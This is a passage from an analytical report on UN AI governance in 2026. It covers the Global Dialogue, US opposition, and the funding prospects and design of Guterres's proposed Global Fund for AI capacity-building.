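- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
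- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Two of the four take up the G77's arguments about capacity, which suggests that the group had real influence on the agenda. None specifies who should invest, how much or by when. The summary also records continuing differences among governments over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) points out.

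### The American refusal

The United States turned against the process soon after letting the resolution through. It spoke out against it at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He said that bureaucracy and centralised control would prevent AI from bringing a better future, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He repeated the point at the Security Council on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

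The United States is still open to some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that in June a senior State Department official saw potential benefits in working with other countries on some security threats. In September the United States and China had a narrow deal on AI incidents. But Washington chooses its partners in these arrangements, and most developing countries are not among them.

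The charge of overreach is wrong about the two bodies as they are, because the panel cannot prescribe policy and the Dialogue cannot adopt rules. The warning about drift is harder to dismiss. On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments must use the Dialogue and the panel to build cooperation, including common baselines for the most advanced systems and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The G77 took a similar line in its May statement. A government that opposes international rules on AI therefore has some reason to be wary of a forum whose supporters hope it will lead to such rules.

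In New Delhi, Kratsios also urged countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. Doing so may well bring some countries working systems sooner than any UN process will, but it would not give them a say in how American companies design those systems. The panel's report also warns that suppliers of computing power can coerce others by threatening to withdraw it.

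### Companies and the people affected

The panel found that private firms largely make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, so taking part in intergovernmental talks gives a country no direct influence over those decisions. The G77 complained in May that a small number of countries and corporations, mainly from the North, control data, infrastructure and computing power, yet the four areas of convergence place no requirements on companies. In Geneva, Guterres called for a child safety pledge under which companies would test any AI system that children can reach, but he cannot force companies to sign it.

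Human rights groups have a different complaint. Straight after the Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups that works on rights online, held a meeting in Geneva with an Indian law school. It brought together people from civil society, academia, industry and international organisations, many of them from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants agreed UN-style AI governance had created places to talk, but had not shown how contributions from outside government affect the results. They wanted affected communities to have "actual agency" instead of symbolic inclusion.

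Participants have no way to trace what they said into the Co-Chairs' summary, so they cannot tell whether they influenced it. The organisers could reply that over 1,000 organisations took part and that, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* shows, outsiders could apply to co-chair thematic discussions, but this answers only a complaint about access.

The two complaints conflict. The G77 wants decisions to stay with governments, while these groups want more power for people outside government, including those whose own governments may be using AI to watch them. Giving a developing country's government more influence does not necessarily help its citizens to be heard.

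### Can a universal forum agree on anything specific?

Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator. The Geneva summary supports this view. Hardly any government would object to protecting children or closing skills gaps, and the Co-Chairs had to leave open the questions on which governments disagree.

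Supporters of the UN process contrast it with rule-making by smaller groups. Before the Geneva meeting, Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, warned that if the meeting failed, "exclusive clubs" would go on writing the rules, as iAfrica's *Morocco's UN envoy calls for inclusive global AI governance* reports. Smaller groups do admit some developing countries. This summer France brought Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya into talks among advanced economies, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But the hosts decide whom to invite, and they tend to choose large countries.

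The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a harder test. The resolution calls for "common understandings", which the Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea, have to seek in time for the Compact's review that September. The resolution does not define how governments are to agree. If the Co-Chairs insist on consensus, the United States can block any text it dislikes. If they go ahead without US agreement, the result will lack the support of the country with three quarters of the computing power in the panel's count. At the review, the G77 has enough votes to keep both bodies, but it cannot compel the United States to take part.

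## Would a Global Fund for AI meet the demand for capacity?

The Advisory Body wanted a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", the gap between countries that can develop, adapt and govern AI and those that cannot. The fund would have the modest aim of giving the poorest countries enough skilled people, data and computing power to start using AI for their own purposes, without trying to bring them level with the leading countries.

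In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General only for voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity-building. Guterres responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), which outlines a Global Fund for AI, including how it might be run and who might pay for it.

### Why the poorest countries would need grants

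Guterres divides countries into five tiers of AI maturity and matches each with the kinds of finance it can realistically attract.

| Tier | What countries in it typically have | Likely sources of finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable electricity and internet, few experts, little usable data, usually no AI strategy | Their own budgets, aid, philanthropy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries, pilot projects, a small pool of specialists | Their own budgets, aid, philanthropy |
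| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized computing centres, stronger university courses, some start-ups | Development banks, philanthropy and public-private partnerships |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use in government and business, access to advanced cloud services | Development banks, philanthropy and public-private partnerships |
| 4, "AI developers" | The ability to train large models | Private investors and lenders |

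He does not list the countries in each tier, but expects the bottom two to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states.

Private lenders avoid these tiers because the likely returns are too low for the risk. A data centre earns money by selling computing time, so it may never repay a loan where the power fails and few local firms would buy that time. Guterres therefore recommends starting with a small amount of local computing, topped up with cloud services and funded by grants. He expects development banks to be readier to lend to a country once it reaches tier 1. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a country that has moved up a tier this way.

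The fund would pay for what he calls "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning a basic level of skills, computing, data and models, together with a national AI strategy and international collaboration. The strategy is the cheapest of these, yet in 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries did not have one.

Minimum capacity also matters for the G77's other demand, a say in governance. Officials who have never tested a model will have little to contribute at a meeting on technical standards. Guterres gives participation in such talks as one of the reasons to pay for basic capacity.

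### How far $3 billion would go

Guterres suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. The April 2024 draft of the Compact aimed for $100 million at launch.

The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable, meaning they belong to at least one of the three groups he expects to fill the bottom tiers. If the money were divided equally among them, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. Fewer countries would probably receive money, since the 92 include Singapore, which has little need for the help.

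An equal division is close to what Guterres has in mind, since he expects minimum capacity to be "of similar scale" everywhere, at least at first. Equal grants make sense for a national AI centre or a strategy, because every country needs one. They make less sense for training, because a grant of $33 million would be worth about 25 cents per person in Ethiopia and over $3,000 per person in Tuvalu.

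A server with eight leading AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, so even the lower figure could pay for a small cluster, some staff and a training programme. It would not enable a country to develop advanced models. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its largest, the whole UN fund would equal about a third of one per cent of that amount.

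The fund would also do little for the larger members of the G77. Countries such as Brazil and India are well above tier 0, so they could expect donated services and help with coordination but little cash. The fund would not meet the G77's demand for technology transfer on favourable terms either, because companies would still decide what to share.

A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and other stakeholders, including recipients' representatives, would guide the fund's decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would let civil society and smaller donors give their views. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals. Guterres leaves open how many seats the recipients would have and whether donors could outvote them, which is a large gap for a bloc that has spent three years asking for a say.

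### Who might pay

Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the money. Guterres adds several less conventional sources, all of them voluntary.

The most ambitious is a contribution from large technology platforms of perhaps 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate and $2 trillion at the higher one. This is feasible, since the five largest American technology companies had combined revenue of about $2 trillion in 2025. If they all gave 0.05% of that revenue, they would raise $1 billion in a year. At 0.01%, they would need five years.

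Guterres's model here is Unitaid, a global health agency that has received more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. That is roughly $130 million a year, and at that pace it would take more than seven years to raise $1 billion. Passengers have to pay the charge because governments add it to the ticket, but technology companies could decline to give. So could cryptocurrency exchanges, which Guterres also hopes will donate a small share of their transactions.

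His second borrowed idea is to raise money through bonds, as is done for Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges. Gavi gets the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. But these bonds only bring forward money that governments have already promised, and an AI fund has no such promises to borrow against. Bonds also suit buildings and power lines better than AI chips, which may be obsolete long before donors finish paying for them.

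Under a debt swap, a creditor would cancel part of a country's debt if the country invested an equivalent amount in AI. The swap would not loosen the budget if the country had to spend the same amount, although Guterres presents it as immediate budget relief. The money would stay in the country, but the government might have preferred to spend it on schools.

Development banks could lend alongside the fund, which would stretch its grants further but leave the recipients with loans to repay.

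The model for spending the money is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. National bodies design the programmes, independent experts review them, and further payments depend on results. On average, that fund spends in about a year what the AI fund would spend in total. Its results are also easier to count, because health ministries can report how many people received treatment, whereas there is no agreed measure of a country's ability to use AI.

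The Scientific Panel's brief on capacity-building, published in November 2026, adds to this doubt. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that figures for computing, models and training measure only part of capacity, which also depends on expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Yet Guterres's examples of milestones for debt swaps are computing infrastructure, numbers of trained professionals and national strategies. Payment by results would work badly if countries could earn it by buying servers and publishing a strategy without carrying it out.

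### Still no money

Guterres has promoted the fund repeatedly since. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). This is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon, Apple and Alphabet.

In April, during preparations for the Global Dialogue, the G77 complained that the fund "appears to be absent" from the planned programme. It asked for more attention to financing for infrastructure, capacity-building and developing countries' participation. The written consultations suggest that other governments also gave priority to capacity-building. Brookings reports that governments were the only group of participants to rank it first, while most other groups put safety first.

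At the Geneva meeting in July, the G77 called on governments to put the voluntary financing options into operation and make financing an integral part of AI governance. It wanted capacity-building to go beyond isolated training courses and strengthen universities, regulators and research centres. It cited Guterres's report but did not name the Global Fund, although three months earlier it had complained that the organisers had left the fund out. The group may have wanted to keep other options open.

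Ten days later, in Shanghai, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He also said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building. The network has progressed faster than the fund, probably because a government can nominate a centre it already runs without contributing money to a shared fund.

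On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had planned no negotiated text but expected "calls to action and pledges", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). As an example of the gap in capacity, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents, while low-income countries have six.

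The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's account gives no amounts. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. This is a sensible idea for small states. If ten countries each put half of an $11 million grant into a joint facility, it would have $55 million and would be less likely to stand idle than ten small ones.

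As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly pledged any money to the Global Fund for AI. allAfrica's coverage of Bridgetown, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), still describes the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". He leaves office at the end of the month, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists building on the fund among his successor's key tasks. The United Nations tracker for the Compact lists only one milestone for the financing request, the submission of the 2025 report, and marks that milestone completed.

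Judging by a smaller UN fund, the money will be hard to find. The Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023, supports work on AI governance, digital public infrastructure and open-source software. By March 2026 it had commitments of $8.6 million, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Even the low end of Guterres's range is more than 100 times that. The donors were nine governments and three philanthropic organisations, and none were technology companies. Three of the governments, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, belong to the G77, so the bloc has wealthy members that could make the first pledge to a Global Fund for AI themselves.

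### Help from elsewhere

Countries that need capacity now have other possible sources. China announced an AI capacity-building plan in September 2024, promising training for developing countries, and followed it in July 2026 with a cooperation action plan covering eight areas, including computing and open ecosystems. Brookings reports that 29 countries signed an agreement that same month to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

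It is unclear how much money the new organisation will have or how much say its other members will get. For a government that needs trained staff and working systems, the organisation may still be a better prospect than a UN fund with no donors. The two are not strictly rivals, since China has also offered a centre to the UN network. But an organisation that one AI power proposed and will probably host cannot offer neutrality, which is the UN's main selling point.

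American money is going instead to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. The State Department plans three awards under it of between $1 million and $50 million, and the largest could exceed the UN fund's average grant per country. The awards will pay for a system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs. This is useful to Panama but does not teach anyone there to build or test AI.

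The largest planned fund is Africa's. In 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, 20 times the UN's upper figure and equal to about $1.1 billion for each of the continent's 54 countries. Guterres cautions that several recent announcements of AI funding did not identify where the money would come from, but he does not say whether this was one of them. His best argument for a global fund is that even if the African fund materialises, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing. Regional and bilateral schemes support countries where their sponsors have interests, and small island states in the Pacific could easily be left out of all of them.

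### Is a new fund the right answer?

Several rich governments objected to new funds during the Compact talks because existing ones might be enough. Guterres acknowledges that a new fund could duplicate administration, compete with other funds and lead to too many pilot projects that never grow, and he cites the fragmentation of climate finance as a warning. But he argues, following the Advisory Body, that no existing fund has both the mandate and the scale. The UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, for example, has little AI expertise, struggles to raise private money and does not always pay governments directly.

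These limits are real, but they could equally be reasons to reform that fund. Giving it a separate section for AI, with its own experts and permission to pay governments, would avoid setting up another secretariat. The objection is an argument against creating a new institution more than against spending the money. It also does not apply to Guterres's proposal for a platform where existing funders would compare plans, which would be worth having even if the Global Fund for AI never opened.

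Falling aid is a harder problem. The United States, Britain, Germany and France have all cut their aid budgets, and a government that gives to an AI fund may take the money from vaccines or food. Guterres answers that cutting AI investment now would be short-sighted, because the technology will shape economies for decades. That may be right, but he doesn't estimate what a dollar spent on AI capacity would achieve compared with a dollar spent on health. One of his few figures on results is that over 87% of graduates of a German training programme for officials implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. Governments that send officials on such a course are probably planning a strategy already, so the figure is weak evidence that the training had an effect.

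The panel's brief provides better evidence, but only for the benefits of AI applications designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture. A donor could reasonably conclude that it should pay for those applications first, and for general capacity only where the applications need it.

The UN's own shortage of cash is only a partial obstacle to the fund, because contributions would be separate from the dues that pay for the regular budget, and Guterres suggests that development banks could help run it. The shortage would still matter in the recipient countries, where he is counting on UN agencies to help deliver the projects.

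Voluntary funding also leaves recipients dependent on donors. A fund that closes after a few years can buy servers and train engineers, but someone still has to pay for electricity and salaries after it closes. Guterres expects countries to move on to development loans then. That is a poor option for countries already deep in debt, and the engineers may well emigrate if they lose their posts.

Countries could also become dependent on suppliers. Guterres suggests that companies could provide computing credits or training at cost, or below the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A ministry that builds its services on cheap credits may find it expensive to switch providers when the credits run out. He wants such help to be given only at the recipients' request and warns against undue commercial influence on the fund, but these safeguards would not stop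 a country from becoming tied to one provider.

Many countries would be worse off refusing the offers, because they have no realistic way to build everything at home, but they can bargain over the terms. In Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that the power to cut off a supplier's models in an emergency had to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. A buyer also needs to know when a product is failing. The panel found in its brief that test sets developed with native speakers let countries check how AI systems perform in their own languages. Such tests cost far less than a data centre, and a government could start on them without waiting for the fund.
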